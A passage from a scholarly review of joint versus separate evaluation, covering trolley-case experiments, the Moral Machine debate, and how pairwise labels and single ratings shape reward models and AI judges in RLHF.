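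Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, in *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, describe an experiment in which a man named Bob can fire a rocket to destroy a missile that will otherwise kill two people. One rocket is certain to kill one bystander, and another has a 25% chance of killing four. The expected number of deaths is the same:

1 × 1 = 0.25 × 4 = 1

People who considered only one rocket were about equally confident that Bob should fire it, whichever rocket it was. People who had to assume that Bob would fire one of the two preferred the rocket that spread the risk. Nelkin and colleagues see no conflict between these answers, because the alternative to firing a rocket was doing nothing when people considered only one, and firing the other rocket when they considered both. A person can be very confident that Bob should fire the first rocket rather than let two people die, and just as confident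 that he should fire the second, which spreads the risk, if he has both.

It is harder to defend reversals in prices this way. Let v(A) and v(B) be what two options are worth to a buyer, and v(0) the value of buying neither. If

v(A) − v(0) > v(B) − v(0)

then v(A) > v(B), because v(0) is the same on both sides. A buyer who would pay more for the intact dictionary when each is alone, and more for the larger one when they are together, does not have one stable value for each. Permissions don't subtract like this, and neither does confidence, since a person can be completely sure that a slightly better plan is better. A reversal in moral verdicts is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than a reversal in prices.

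### Whether extra options free intuition or mislead it

Philosophers were already arguing about added options in the 1990s. Unger (1996), in *Living High and Letting Die*, used them to argue that people's ordinary reactions to moral cases are often distorted. In one of his cases, an empty trolley is rolling towards six people, and someone at a remote control has four options:

| Option | Who dies |
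|---|---|
| Do nothing | Six people on the main track |
| Change switch A | Three people on a side track |
| Change switch B | Two passengers in a light trolley that collides with the empty one |
| Start a heavy man's roller skates | The man, whose body stops the trolley |

According to Unger, most people think it is good to send the skater into the trolley's path. Without the two middle options, most call the same act terribly wrong. But people who consider the two cases side by side say the conduct is morally the same in both.

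These three judgments cannot all be right, and Unger rejects the negative verdict in the two-option case. His "Liberation Hypothesis" is that people's basic values favor reducing serious loss, but other psychological factors often stop them from judging accordingly, and the extra options remove the influence of those factors. People tend to see the six as having a problem that is theirs alone, and the skater as an outsider whom nobody may use to solve it. This grouping has less influence on their judgment when the case includes other people elsewhere whom the agent could also sacrifice.

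Unger also considered a rival explanation, the "Fanaticism Hypothesis", that the extra options disorient people and make them forget a central prohibition on harming the innocent. He argued against it by changing the cases so that the skater loses only a foot when the trolley is stopped. Most people still object at first when there are two options, but almost everyone approves when there are four. Unger finds it implausible that a person must be a fanatic to accept the loss of one foot to save six lives. The extra options also do more than prompt people to count the dead, since Unger reports similar approval in a version where each option harms exactly one person and the skater's lost foot is the smallest injury.

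Unger's method relies on joint evaluation twice. It gives the agent added options, and the verdict that the two cases are the same comes most clearly from people who see both at once. A defender of separate evaluation could reply that comparing the cases makes people overlook a difference between them. Kamm (1998), in *Grouping and the Imposition of Loss*, pointed out that one can consistently think an act impermissible in one context and permissible in another. Suppose that pushing a man in front of a trolley would paralyze him, and that this would be wrong if the only alternative were to let five people die. Now suppose the agent is permitted to divert the trolley onto another track, where it would kill the same man, and is about to do so. Under what Kamm calls the Principle of Secondary Permissibility, pushing him becomes permissible because it is better for him than what the agent would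 otherwise do.

The principle does not justify the approval that Unger reports. His middle options would kill other people and leave the skater unharmed, so they give the skater no reason to prefer being crushed. Kamm compares Unger's technique to the framing effects studied by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a change of presentation changes people's answers. The comparison supports the suspicion that the extra options mislead people but doesn't prove it, because philosophers can disagree about which factors are relevant. David Lewis accepted that Unger's way of grouping people explained the reactions but denied that it was morally irrelevant.

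The factual claims also need better evidence than Unger gives. He reports what "most" people say, without counts, and he warns that someone who has just approved of the four-option case tends to approve of the two-option case as well. He tried to address this by giving people the cases in different orders. In the later boxcar experiments, adding a chance to divert a second boxcar hardly raised the proportion who would drop the man, although those experiments added a second emergency rather than another way of ending the first. *Frances Kamm and the Metaphysics of Morality* concludes more generally from Unger's case that properly conducted surveys can challenge the reliability of at least some kinds of moral intuition.

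### How to exploit each mode

In a 2018 article, Sunstein used examples from shopping, politics and law to raise similar doubts about both modes. He and his co-authors had argued for wider comparison in 2001–2002, but by 2018 he thought it "far too simple" to trust joint evaluation on the grounds that it offers more information.

His argument is about how much weight an attribute gets. Suppose an attribute deserves weight w, and people give it weight s in separate evaluation and j in joint evaluation. If the attribute is hard to judge alone, s is likely to be smaller than w. Comparison raises the weight, so j > s, but j may still be below w, or it may exceed w because the contrast is conspicuous or because the difference will never affect anyone's experience. A reversal shows that s and j differ, but not which is closer to w.

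Some of his examples favor comparison. Inexperienced traders who saw one package at a time would pay more for ten valuable baseball cards than for the same ten plus three less valuable ones, but they paid more for the larger package when they saw both. Experienced traders made the same mistake to a lesser degree. It is less clear whether comparison is better in a political example, where one candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanor conviction, and another would create 1,000 jobs and has a clean record. People rated the second more favorably when they saw only one candidate, but preferred the first when they saw both. Comparing the candidates may have corrected voters' neglect of the jobs, but it may also have led them to give too little weight to dishonesty, if that was the offense, or too much to a forecast that no candidate can guarantee.

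A seller can exploit either mode, but by different means. In separate evaluation, according to Sunstein, the seller shows buyers a good feature that they can evaluate and a poor one that they cannot. The owner of the small, intact dictionary would therefore do best to display it alone, with its clean cover and its 10,000 entries. Both facts are true, but most buyers can't judge whether 10,000 entries is a lot. Similarly, the seller of a stereo with mediocre sound can print its distortion figure on the box because most buyers can't interpret it.

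In joint evaluation, the seller needs an easy comparison on something that sounds important, whether or not it matters in use. The maker of a stereo with 0.003% distortion would benefit from displaying it beside one with 0.01%. The buyer sees that the first figure is less than a third of the second, and may never find out that the two stereos sound alike at home. Sellers can also leave an unattractive feature out of the display, and then buyers won't see it in either mode.

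Politicians and campaigners can do the same. The candidate with the conviction should want a debate that compares both candidates' job numbers, while the opponent should want voters to consider that candidate's record alone. Sunstein also cites a study of two public causes, a program to detect skin cancer in farm workers and a fund to protect dolphins' breeding grounds. Among people who saw only one cause, those who saw the dolphins expected more satisfaction from giving, but both groups offered about the same amount. People who saw both causes expected much more satisfaction from helping the farm workers and offered them far more. So a fundraiser for dolphins should avoid the comparison and one for farm workers should invite it, and neither has to say anything false to do so.

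These tactics call for different precautions. Someone who judges an option alone should ask what the usual range is. Buyers of CD players, for example, could judge a model's distortion once they knew the range. Someone who compares two options should ask whether the difference would matter to a person who had only one of them, and who chose the other option for the comparison and why.

### Why the purpose matters and a full view is rare

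Sunstein concluded that the right mode depends on the goal, such as consumer welfare, the prevention of discrimination or optimal deterrence. Consumer welfare depends on how a product affects the person who lives with it, so a buyer may do better to try each pair of loudspeakers separately. An employer who wants to avoid discrimination has reason to compare candidates, as the hiring experiment by Bohnet and her co-authors suggests. Both modes may be inadequate for deterrence, since a juror who compares two outrageous acts may rank them sensibly and still not know how often the authorities catch such offenders.

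Moral questions often involve several goals, and then this advice does not settle which mode to use. A fine can be meant to deter, to express condemnation and to treat like offenders alike. Separate evaluation may be enough to gauge public anger, but equal treatment requires some comparison and deterrence requires calculation. Sunstein thought joint evaluation is often better in law and policy, but that separate evaluation can keep some features of a situation from receiving too much weight.

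Global evaluation would be much better than either mode in the right circumstances. A judge who saw the whole range of relevant options and attributes would know what counts as a large number of lives or a low level of distortion, and nobody could steer the judgment by choosing the second option. But Sunstein conceded that it is often not feasible. A shopper would have to learn about every dictionary on the market. Breaking the task into pairs doesn't make it small, because 20 charities form

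20 × 19 / 2 = 190

pairs, and each pair may draw attention to a different attribute. Even a complete view would not settle how much each attribute ought to count. A buyer who has seen every distortion figure knows which stereo has the lowest, but not whether human ears can tell.

Sunstein kept this position. Sunstein (2023), in *Deciding Inconsistently*, a chapter of his book *Decisions about Decisions*, reaches the same conclusions.

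#### Nudges alone and beside an alternative

Sunstein is also known for defending nudges, policies that change behavior without requiring people to deliberate, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. People often say they prefer traditional policies that inform or educate. Davidai and Shafir (2018), in *Are 'nudges' getting a fair shot?*, found that this preference depends partly on the mode of evaluation. People who compared the two kinds of policy strongly preferred the traditional one. People who judged each policy separately showed a significantly weaker preference, saw nudges as less paternalistic, and were more likely to endorse them.

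Comparing a nudge with an information campaign is fair when the government could run the campaign instead. Someone who dislikes manipulation then has reason to ask why the government chose the nudge, so the alternative matters to the judgment, much as the second child does in Horton's case. If no campaign would work, or the government can't afford one, the comparison makes the nudge look worse than it should.

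Davidai and Shafir also found that people would endorse nudges even in joint evaluation when they learned how effective the policies were relative to each other. Nudges are often more effective, but people can't tell this from a description that leaves out effectiveness. Joint evaluation therefore helps people compare options only on the attributes described to them. Respondents who weren't told how effective the policies were could compare how much each one respected deliberation, but not how much good it did.

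### Whom a self-driving car should spare

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used a website to gather the largest collection of moral comparisons from this period, 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Users chose between two outcomes of accidents in which a self-driving car could not save everyone. In one example, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, and if it swerves, it will kill its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

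The accidents varied nine factors: species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car stayed on course or swerved. Combining so many factors produces millions of possible accidents, far more than anyone could judge. Each user judged 13 in a session, and the researchers estimated the influence of each factor from the whole body of choices. For age, the estimate is

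effect = P(spared if young) − P(spared if old)

averaged over the other factors. It came to 0.49. In an accident that sets the young against the old, the two probabilities add up to 1, so a gap of 0.49 means that users spared the young about three times in four.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users also had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, fit people over less fit people, and high-status people over low-status people. Awad and colleagues did not tell policymakers to follow these preferences. They noted that the ethical rules proposed by a German government commission in 2017 prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age, and warned of a public backlash if a car sacrificed a child.

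Every Moral Machine decision was both a joint evaluation and a forced choice. A user who thought that a car should ignore sex had no way to say so and still had to choose who died. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the lack of an equal-treatment option had produced the apparent preference for inequality. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how manufacturers should program cars, with a separate question for each of eight factors. All participants could choose which group to save, but only a random half could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

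The forced answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% chose to save women, but when they could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did so. Equal treatment was also the most common answer on every other factor except the number of lives. In a third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives, while the other's also depended on age, sex and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% supported the first car.

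Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, objected that the wording favored equality. The first two answers mentioned killing, as in "Kill children and save elderly people", while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. "Killing children and elderly people indiscriminately" would have described the third option just as accurately. Bigman and Gray had foreseen part of this objection. In their second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it on most questions, but Awad and colleagues pointed out that its share fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

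They also had unpublished data. After judging their 13 accidents, users could adjust nine sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning that it should not matter. More than 99% of the users who saw the sliders moved at least one, which gave the researchers answers from 585,531 people. The most common answer still favored humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. It was the midpoint for sex, fitness, inaction and the choice between pedestrians and passengers. The researchers found a clear conflict with the earlier choices only on social status. Users had spared people of high status in the accidents but said on the slider that status should not count.

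The sliders support the Moral Machine's results less than the reply suggests. Each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference based on the choices the user had just made, and people tend to stay near a starting point and to want to look consistent. The results were similar among users who had moved a given slider, which partly answers this worry. But the reply treats the midpoint answers on sex and fitness as confirmation that those preferences were weak, when they equally support Bigman and Gray's claim that most people want cars to ignore such features.

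*Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) identifies a further problem with "treat equally". It doesn't tell the car what to do, because a car that ignores sex still has to hit the man or the woman. The study gave 102 people three versions of an impartial option. They chose it 76% of the time when the car stayed on course, 67% when it chose at random and 61% when it alternated between the two kinds of victim. The table sets these results beside the earlier ones.

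| Feature | Bigman and Gray's second study | Most common slider answer | Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 93% ignore it | Ignore it | 90% impartial |
| Fitness | 89% ignore it | Ignore it | Not asked |
| Social status | 85% ignore it | Ignore it | 74% impartial |
| Age | 61% ignore it | Save the young | 41% impartial |
| Crossing legally | 53% save the lawful | Save the lawful | Not asked |

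The results for sex and status were consistent across all three methods, as were those for fitness across the two methods that included it. The results for age differed. In Bigman and Gray's first study, which used the mildest wording, 77% of participants wanted cars to treat the young and the old equally, compared with 41% in the study by Paulo and colleagues, which spelled out how the car would decide.

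### Comparing and having to choose

The dispute over the Moral Machine is partly about comparison, but Bigman and Gray changed the answers people could choose. Everyone in their first study saw both groups of victims together. The only planned difference was a third answer that let people decline to rank the two groups, so this option caused the collapse of the preference for women. Neither project had people judge a car that killed one group without telling them about the other, so neither can isolate the effect of comparison.

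Separating the two effects requires at least three groups: people who rate one option, people who rate two side by side, and people who must choose between two. Erlandsson's studies of medical projects had all three, and the preference for women came almost entirely from the forced choice. People who rated the projects side by side scored those for children three points higher than those for adults, and 89% of people who had to choose picked the children.

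A forced choice records the direction of a preference but not its strength. If 88 people in 100 lean slightly towards saving women, the percentage is the same as if those 88 felt strongly about it. The Moral Machine partly avoids this problem because its accidents set several factors against one another. Someone who cares a little about sex and a great deal about numbers will usually save the larger group whatever its sex, so the estimate for sex will be small. Awad and colleagues made this point in their reply, and added that users who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, since every accident involved at least one other factor. If millions had done so, they argued, the preference for the young would have disappeared. But those users would have had to invent a rule and apply it over 13 accidents, which is much harder than clicking on an answer that states it.

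Whether the missing answer distorted the results depends on who is making the decision. During the crash, the car can only hit one group or the other, but the engineers and officials who write its rules can also choose equal treatment by leaving age and sex out of the program. The Moral Machine was meant to inform the officials' decision, yet it showed people only the car's options. On age, adding the missing option does not settle what the public wants. Adopting the German rule would go against the views of most people Paulo and colleagues asked, but match those of most people Bigman and Gray asked.

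## How pairwise labels and single ratings shape what AI systems learn (2021–2026)

The Moral Machine's users were helping officials decide what rules cars should follow. Companies that build chatbots use people's choices more directly, as training data. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first use examples to train a language model to follow instructions. People then judge the model's replies, and developers use these judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies numerically. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its replies score higher.

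People can judge an AI system's replies jointly or separately. A pairwise label records which of two replies a judge prefers, and an absolute rating scores one reply on a fixed scale. Lambert (2026) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers do most preference training with pairs. Because human labels are expensive, developers often use another language model as the judge. They give it the same two replies and instructions, such as to ignore the replies' order and length.

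### How a choice becomes a score

Developers usually turn choices into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and assumes that a judge picks A over B with probability

strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the item's score, gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

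Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A reply that scores one point higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins 88%.

During training, the reward model scores both replies in a pair, and the developers adjust it to reduce

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen reply scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Over many pairs, the scores move towards values that predict which replies people chose.

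Some of the information in raters' judgments is lost in training. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer a reply, but according to Lambert most developers keep only the direction. Meta used the strength when it trained Llama 2, by requiring a larger score gap when the preference was stronger, but dropped this for Llama 3 because it was helping less. Ties are also a problem, because the loss function requires a winner and a loser. And no set of scores can represent a cycle, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because A's score, r(A), would have to be higher than itself.

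Absolute ratings need a different loss. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, trained one reward model on ratings from 1 to 7. They rescaled each rating to a number a between 0 and 1 and minimized the average of

(σ(r) − a)²

With single ratings, every reply has its own target. If developers rescale ratings of 1 to 7 to run from 0 to 1, a reply rated 2 has a target of about 0.17, even if it is the best reply available. Pairwise labels can't convey this, because a judge who finds both replies appalling can only report which is less bad, and adding 10 points to every score would leave all the predicted choices unchanged. In mathematics, developers can label each answer correct or incorrect. More recently, they have also built rewards from rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge applies to one reply at a time.

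A trained reward model can score a reply on its own, whether it learned from pairwise labels or single ratings. A model trained on pairs is a little like a shopper who has compared hundreds of dictionaries and can now price one alone. The comparisons give it the sense of scale that Hsee's students lacked. But if people exaggerated some differences while comparing, the model learns the exaggeration too.

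### Two replies to one moral question

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to report a friend who cheated on an exam. One reply advises reporting the friend, and the other advises talking to the friend first. A rater who compares the replies evaluates them jointly. Seeing two things the user could do may well improve the judgment, as learning about the second child does in Horton's case. But the rater still evaluates the cheating separately, without a second moral case, such as a colleague who falsified safety records, that might show how serious it is.

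Much of the argument for comparison in moral matters was about comparing cases, such as the injured child and the repainted cars. But raters who compare a reply recommending $1 million for the child with one recommending $2 million know no more about the cars than a juror who hears only the child's case. A company could collect millions of such pairwise labels and train a model to reproduce the same pattern of penalties that fails the coherence test.

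The formula shows why the labels would not correct this. Write r(x, A) for the score of reply A to prompt x, and let c(x) be any number that depends only on the prompt. Then

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The number cancels, so pairs of replies to the same prompt provide no direct evidence about how replies to different prompts rank against each other. A single reward model scores the replies to every prompt, and what it learns from one prompt carries over to others. Raters may also remember earlier prompts. But no label compares replies to different prompts, so training doesn't directly penalize the model for misranking them.

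Replies to the same prompt may also give the same advice and differ only in wording, length or tone. Comparing them then draws the rater's attention to those differences.

#### Datasets that compared situations

A few researchers collected comparisons between moral situations. *Scruples* (2020) is a dataset in two parts. The larger part contains 32,766 anecdotes from people who asked an online community whether they had broken a norm, along with 626,714 judgments of those anecdotes. The other part contains 10,000 dilemmas, each pairing actions from two different anecdotes. Annotators picked the less ethical action in each pair, such as "telling people to be quiet" over "saying thank you".

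*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, a system that researchers trained on 1.7 million moral judgments. Most of these concerned a single situation, but Delphi also had a "relative mode", which picked the more acceptable of two actions. The researchers trained this mode on the *Scruples* dilemmas with the labels reversed. They thought the pairs taught Delphi to compare moral implications, which judgments of independent actions could not do. These labels are much closer to what Sunstein and colleagues wanted than pairs of chatbot replies are.

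*Scruples* cannot show what difference the comparison made, because its two parts differ in other ways. The anecdotes average about 410 tokens (words or parts of words), while the paired actions are short phrases without the surrounding story. An annotator who reads only that someone told people to be quiet has to guess whether, for example, that person was hushing a theatre audience or silencing a witness. The community also judged who was to blame, while the annotators judged which action was less ethical.

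Critics also doubted that all of Delphi's data was about morality. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) cites Delphi's verdict that drinking soy milk despite an allergy is bad, which is medical advice. Likewise, whether someone "should" do homework depends on whether the question is about the person's desires, goals or rules. Comparison may hide this problem, because an annotator who must pick the less ethical of two actions will produce a moral ranking even if neither action raises a moral question.

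### What the boxcar choices would teach a model

Barak-Corren and Bazerman's first boxcar experiment can show how much the choice of labels might matter. Either switch kills one man, but the drop switch saves five people and the divert switch saves three. A developer could train one model on the answers of people who saw only one dilemma and another on the answers of people who saw both.

The Bradley–Terry formula also runs backwards. If a proportion P of people act and the rest do nothing, then

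r(act) − r(do nothing) = ln(P / (1 − P))

This quantity is called the log-odds of acting. With doing nothing set at zero, the people who saw one dilemma give scores of

divert: ln(0.755 / 0.245) ≈ 1.13
drop: ln(0.41 / 0.59) ≈ −0.36

People who saw both dilemmas had three options, so the example needs an extension of the formula in which each option's share is proportional to e^r. Dividing each switch's share by the share who flipped neither gives

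divert: ln(0.181 / 0.372) ≈ −0.72
drop: ln(0.447 / 0.372) ≈ 0.18

The two models would rank the acts in opposite orders. The table's middle row applies the same formula to the choices we would expect, under the earlier assumptions, if nobody had changed their mind.

| Source of the scores | Divert | Drop | Predicted share preferring divert to drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas seen alone | 1.13 | −0.36 | 82% |
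| Dilemmas seen together, if nobody changed their mind | 0.34 | 0.51 | 46% |
| Dilemmas seen together, actual choices | −0.72 | 0.18 | 29% |

The middle row shows that dropping would have come out ahead even if comparison had changed no one's opinion, so it would be a mistake to read too much into the reversal. Between the middle row and the last, comparison lowers the score for diverting by about one point and the score for dropping by about a third of a point.

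The example also assumes that doing nothing is worth the same in both dilemmas, though it leaves five people dead in one and three in the other. Without that assumption, the separate scores don't share a scale. This is the c(x) problem again, because the answers to each dilemma fix only the gap between acting and not acting. The formula also treats disagreement as random variation around a common score. But many of those who chose to kill one man to save five were probably following different principles from many of those who refused to kill anyone, so an average score describes neither group.

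The three-option formula also assumes that if doing nothing became unavailable, the people who had chosen it would divide between the switches in the same ratio as everyone else. For the second boxcar experiment, this predicts that 65% of these people would choose to drop the man when asked what they would do, and 71% when asked what they should do. Among those who then picked a switch, the actual figures were 68% (19 of 28) and 62% (18 of 29), a reasonable match for so few people.

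Ordinary pairwise labels for the drop dilemma should resemble the first row of the table, not the last. A chatbot's rater would see a prompt describing only that dilemma, with one reply in favor of opening the trapdoor and another against it, and so would know no more than people who saw the dilemma alone. Getting the last row would require a prompt that describes both emergencies, or a dataset that, like the *Scruples* dilemmas, compares acts from different situations.

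### When ratings and choices disagree

Bansal and colleagues measured how often ratings and pairwise labels conflict when the replies stay the same. They used replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, to a range of everyday instructions. People and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a now outdated OpenAI model, rated single replies from 1 to 7 and also judged pairs, which they could call equal. The researchers then checked whether the reply with the higher rating won the comparison.

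| Result for a pair of replies | Human judges (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and comparison agree | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Equal ratings, but one reply wins | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Different ratings, but the replies come out equal | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| The lower-rated reply wins | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The labels therefore conflicted for 59.4% of pairs with human judges and 58% with the AI judge. The paper's introduction swaps these two figures. Most conflicts involved a tie in one mode and a winner in the other. Full reversals, like the one with Hsee's dictionaries, made up 14.2% of the human comparisons and 8.9% of the AI ones.

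Much of the human inconsistency may have nothing to do with the mode. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's choices between replies with the majority view of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". Scoring the table the same way gives 63.1% agreement between human ratings and human comparisons. By this rough measure, changing the mode caused no more conflict than changing the judge. The replies in conflicting pairs were also closer in quality, and we would expect a second opinion to differ on close pairs.

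The researchers thought that annotators attended to different things when rating replies and when comparing them, but their evidence leaves it unclear which method favored denser replies. According to their summary, human annotators gave denser replies higher ratings but preferred accuracy when comparing. In one of their examples, however, the annotators who compared the replies preferred the denser one, while those who rated it alone marked it down for its density.

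The choice of labels still affected the trained systems. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, excluding ties. They used each to select the best of 64 replies from Alpaca, and human judges compared the selected replies with those of an older OpenAI model. Alpaca's unselected replies won 33.9% of the time, those selected by the ratings model 39.2%, and those selected by the comparison model 45.1%. When people rated replies one at a time instead, the two methods produced similar gains of 5 and 4.3 points. A developer who trains on comparisons will therefore see a larger improvement when testing with comparisons than with ratings.

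GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons were ties 47.1% of the time, and these were left out of the second reward model's training data. The researchers recorded a tie whenever GPT-3.5-Turbo's choice changed with the order of the replies, so a tie did not necessarily mean that it judged them equal. Dropping ties would matter more if people were judging moral questions, because someone who thinks two courses of action are equally acceptable has made a moral judgment, as did the people who wanted cars to treat men and women equally. A model trained with a loss that accepts only a winner and a loser cannot learn that judgment.

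### Confident tone and missing ties

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether distractor features influence AI judges more in comparisons than in single ratings. These features attract a judge but are irrelevant to the stated criterion. The researchers recorded which reply each judge preferred in pairs of chatbot replies to general questions. They then instructed a language model to rewrite the losing reply in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style without changing its factual content, including any mistakes. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten reply.

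The judges were two sizes each of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. The figures are averages over the three styles.

| Judge | Flips in absolute scoring | Flips in pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 8.9% | 32.3% |

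Overall, about 35% of pairwise verdicts flipped, compared with 9% of absolute ones. Larger models were not consistently less likely to flip their verdicts. Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT models because their choices depended heavily on the order of the replies and the researchers lacked the access needed to correct for this.

In a second test, the researchers wrote prompts with formatting rules that a program could check, such as using exactly three paragraphs, so the judgments had correct answers. They told the judges to consider only whether a reply followed the rules. When both replies followed all of them, absolute scores tied 85% to 93% of the time. In comparisons, the judges could declare a tie but did so only 2% to 7% of the time, and they tended to favor the more assertive, elaborate or flattering reply. The two larger judges often preferred a confident-sounding reply that broke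 one or two rules to a correct one in comparisons, but their absolute scores remained about as accurate as before.

The first test is harder to interpret. Nobody told the judges that tone was irrelevant to a good answer, and a more polite reply to a general question may be a better one. A method that often gives two replies the same score also has fewer opportunities to reverse their order. But the formatting test partly addresses both concerns, because it explicitly ruled out tone and absolute scoring still caught the broken rules.

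Tripathi and colleagues also found cycles on another dataset, where Llama 3 judges preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 7.6% of cases for the larger model and 10.8% for the smaller. When the judges ranked three replies, replacing the third with a different one reversed the order of the first two in 7.1% and 10.5% of cases. A third option has a similar effect on trolley judgments, but here the third reply could not be relevant to which of the other two was better.

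#### Newer judges

Tests on later models gave more mixed results. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave two sets of replies nearly the same average scores. The gaps were 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale and could easily be due to chance. When comparing the replies directly, the same models still picked winners, but on many questions the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison. A developer who collected only one label per pair would have recorded these verdicts as preferences.

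*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) provides evidence in favor of pairwise comparison. When GPT-5 scored replies one at a time from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. The researchers then had GPT-5 compare the replies in 3,662 tied pairs where one reply was better according to a reference standard. It picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time. These ties hid real differences in quality, whereas in Tripathi and colleagues' formatting test the replies were equally good and a tie was the right answer.

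Absolute scores can also shift in ways that don't affect comparisons. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that AI judges' scores for single replies varied with the language of the text, but the better reply in each pair usually scored at least as high as the worse one in every language. A shift that affects both replies equally cancels, like c(x), when one score is subtracted from the other. The result looks somewhat stronger than it is because ties count as correct, so a judge that gave every reply the same score would be rated 100% accurate.

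The most direct test of how irrelevant features affect newer AI judges used speech. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied six AI judges of recorded speech, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked 15 people to compare some of the clips. All five judges that could make comparisons favored a clip over a quieter version of it, though one gave both versions the same score when it scored them separately. When two clips had the same meaning, the judges chose the one with richer wording 71% of the time, compared with 55% for people.

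Both people and AI judges favored the louder clip, with a preference rate of 61% for people and an average of 58% for the judges. Irrelevant features also affected single scores. Four of five judges gave reliably different scores to the same sentence depending on the speaker's emotion, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored happy and angry deliveries higher than neutral ones.

### Lawyers, rubrics and length

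The best recent evidence in favor of comparison comes from human experts. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practicing lawyers to judge AI-written legal work on 30 tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each piece under instructions to make it excellent, good or intermediate. For each task, a lawyer either scored three pieces against a rubric written by legal experts or compared the same kinds of work in pairs. The researchers then checked how well each method recovered the intended order of quality.

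| Measure | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended order, averaged over tasks | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Higher-quality work preferred or scored higher | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time for each judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The correlations are based on all the lawyers' pooled judgments on a task. Pooling cancels many individual errors, so the gap looks wider in the correlations than in the percentages. Comparison also did better with all eight AI judges, including GPT-5.4.

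Unlike the single scores in Tripathi and colleagues' study, these rubrics award points for specific elements and subtract them for faults such as invented facts. About three-quarters of the time, two pieces of different quality earned the same points on a given criterion. The instructions to Claude varied qualities such as depth of analysis and willingness to take a position, which a rubric that lists required elements may not measure. Removing the penalties substantially improved the rubric results with GPT-5.4 as the judge but made little difference with the lawyers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other rubrics might do better, and suggest that rubrics could also guide comparisons.

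Length complicates the result further, because the better work was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs. The lawyers could have recovered much of the intended order by favoring the longer document. They did not always choose the longer document, since that would have produced a success rate of 99.3%, but length could still have swayed them. To test this, the researchers regenerated the weaker work so that it was longer than the excellent work, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs. They had preferred the excellent work 70.3% of the time before the change, but only 43.7% afterwards.

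Yang and colleagues estimated the contribution of length with a simple model. Let L be the advantage associated with being longer and Q the advantage from everything else:

before = 50% + Q + L
after = 50% + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 points, which leaves Q = 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance (confidence interval about 44% to 94%). This calculation is valid only if rewriting changed nothing except which document was longer. But a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions and risks, so some of this 66% could be a justified preference for better work.

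Sunstein's argument that comparison raises the weight of some attributes, for better or worse, helps reconcile Tripathi's and Yang's results. When the better document was longer, comparison helped the lawyers find it, but when the researchers reversed the lengths, the same lawyers chose the worse document more often than not. In the formatting test, confident tone worked against quality from the start. The lawyers only compared the altered documents, so it is unknown whether rubric scores would have changed. If they had stayed the same, the case for absolute rating would be much stronger.

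### Which results concern moral judgment

The measurements of AI judges and the evidence about moral judgment hardly overlap.

| Work | Who judged | What they judged | Moral cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scruples* | People | Anecdotes and pairs of actions | Yes |
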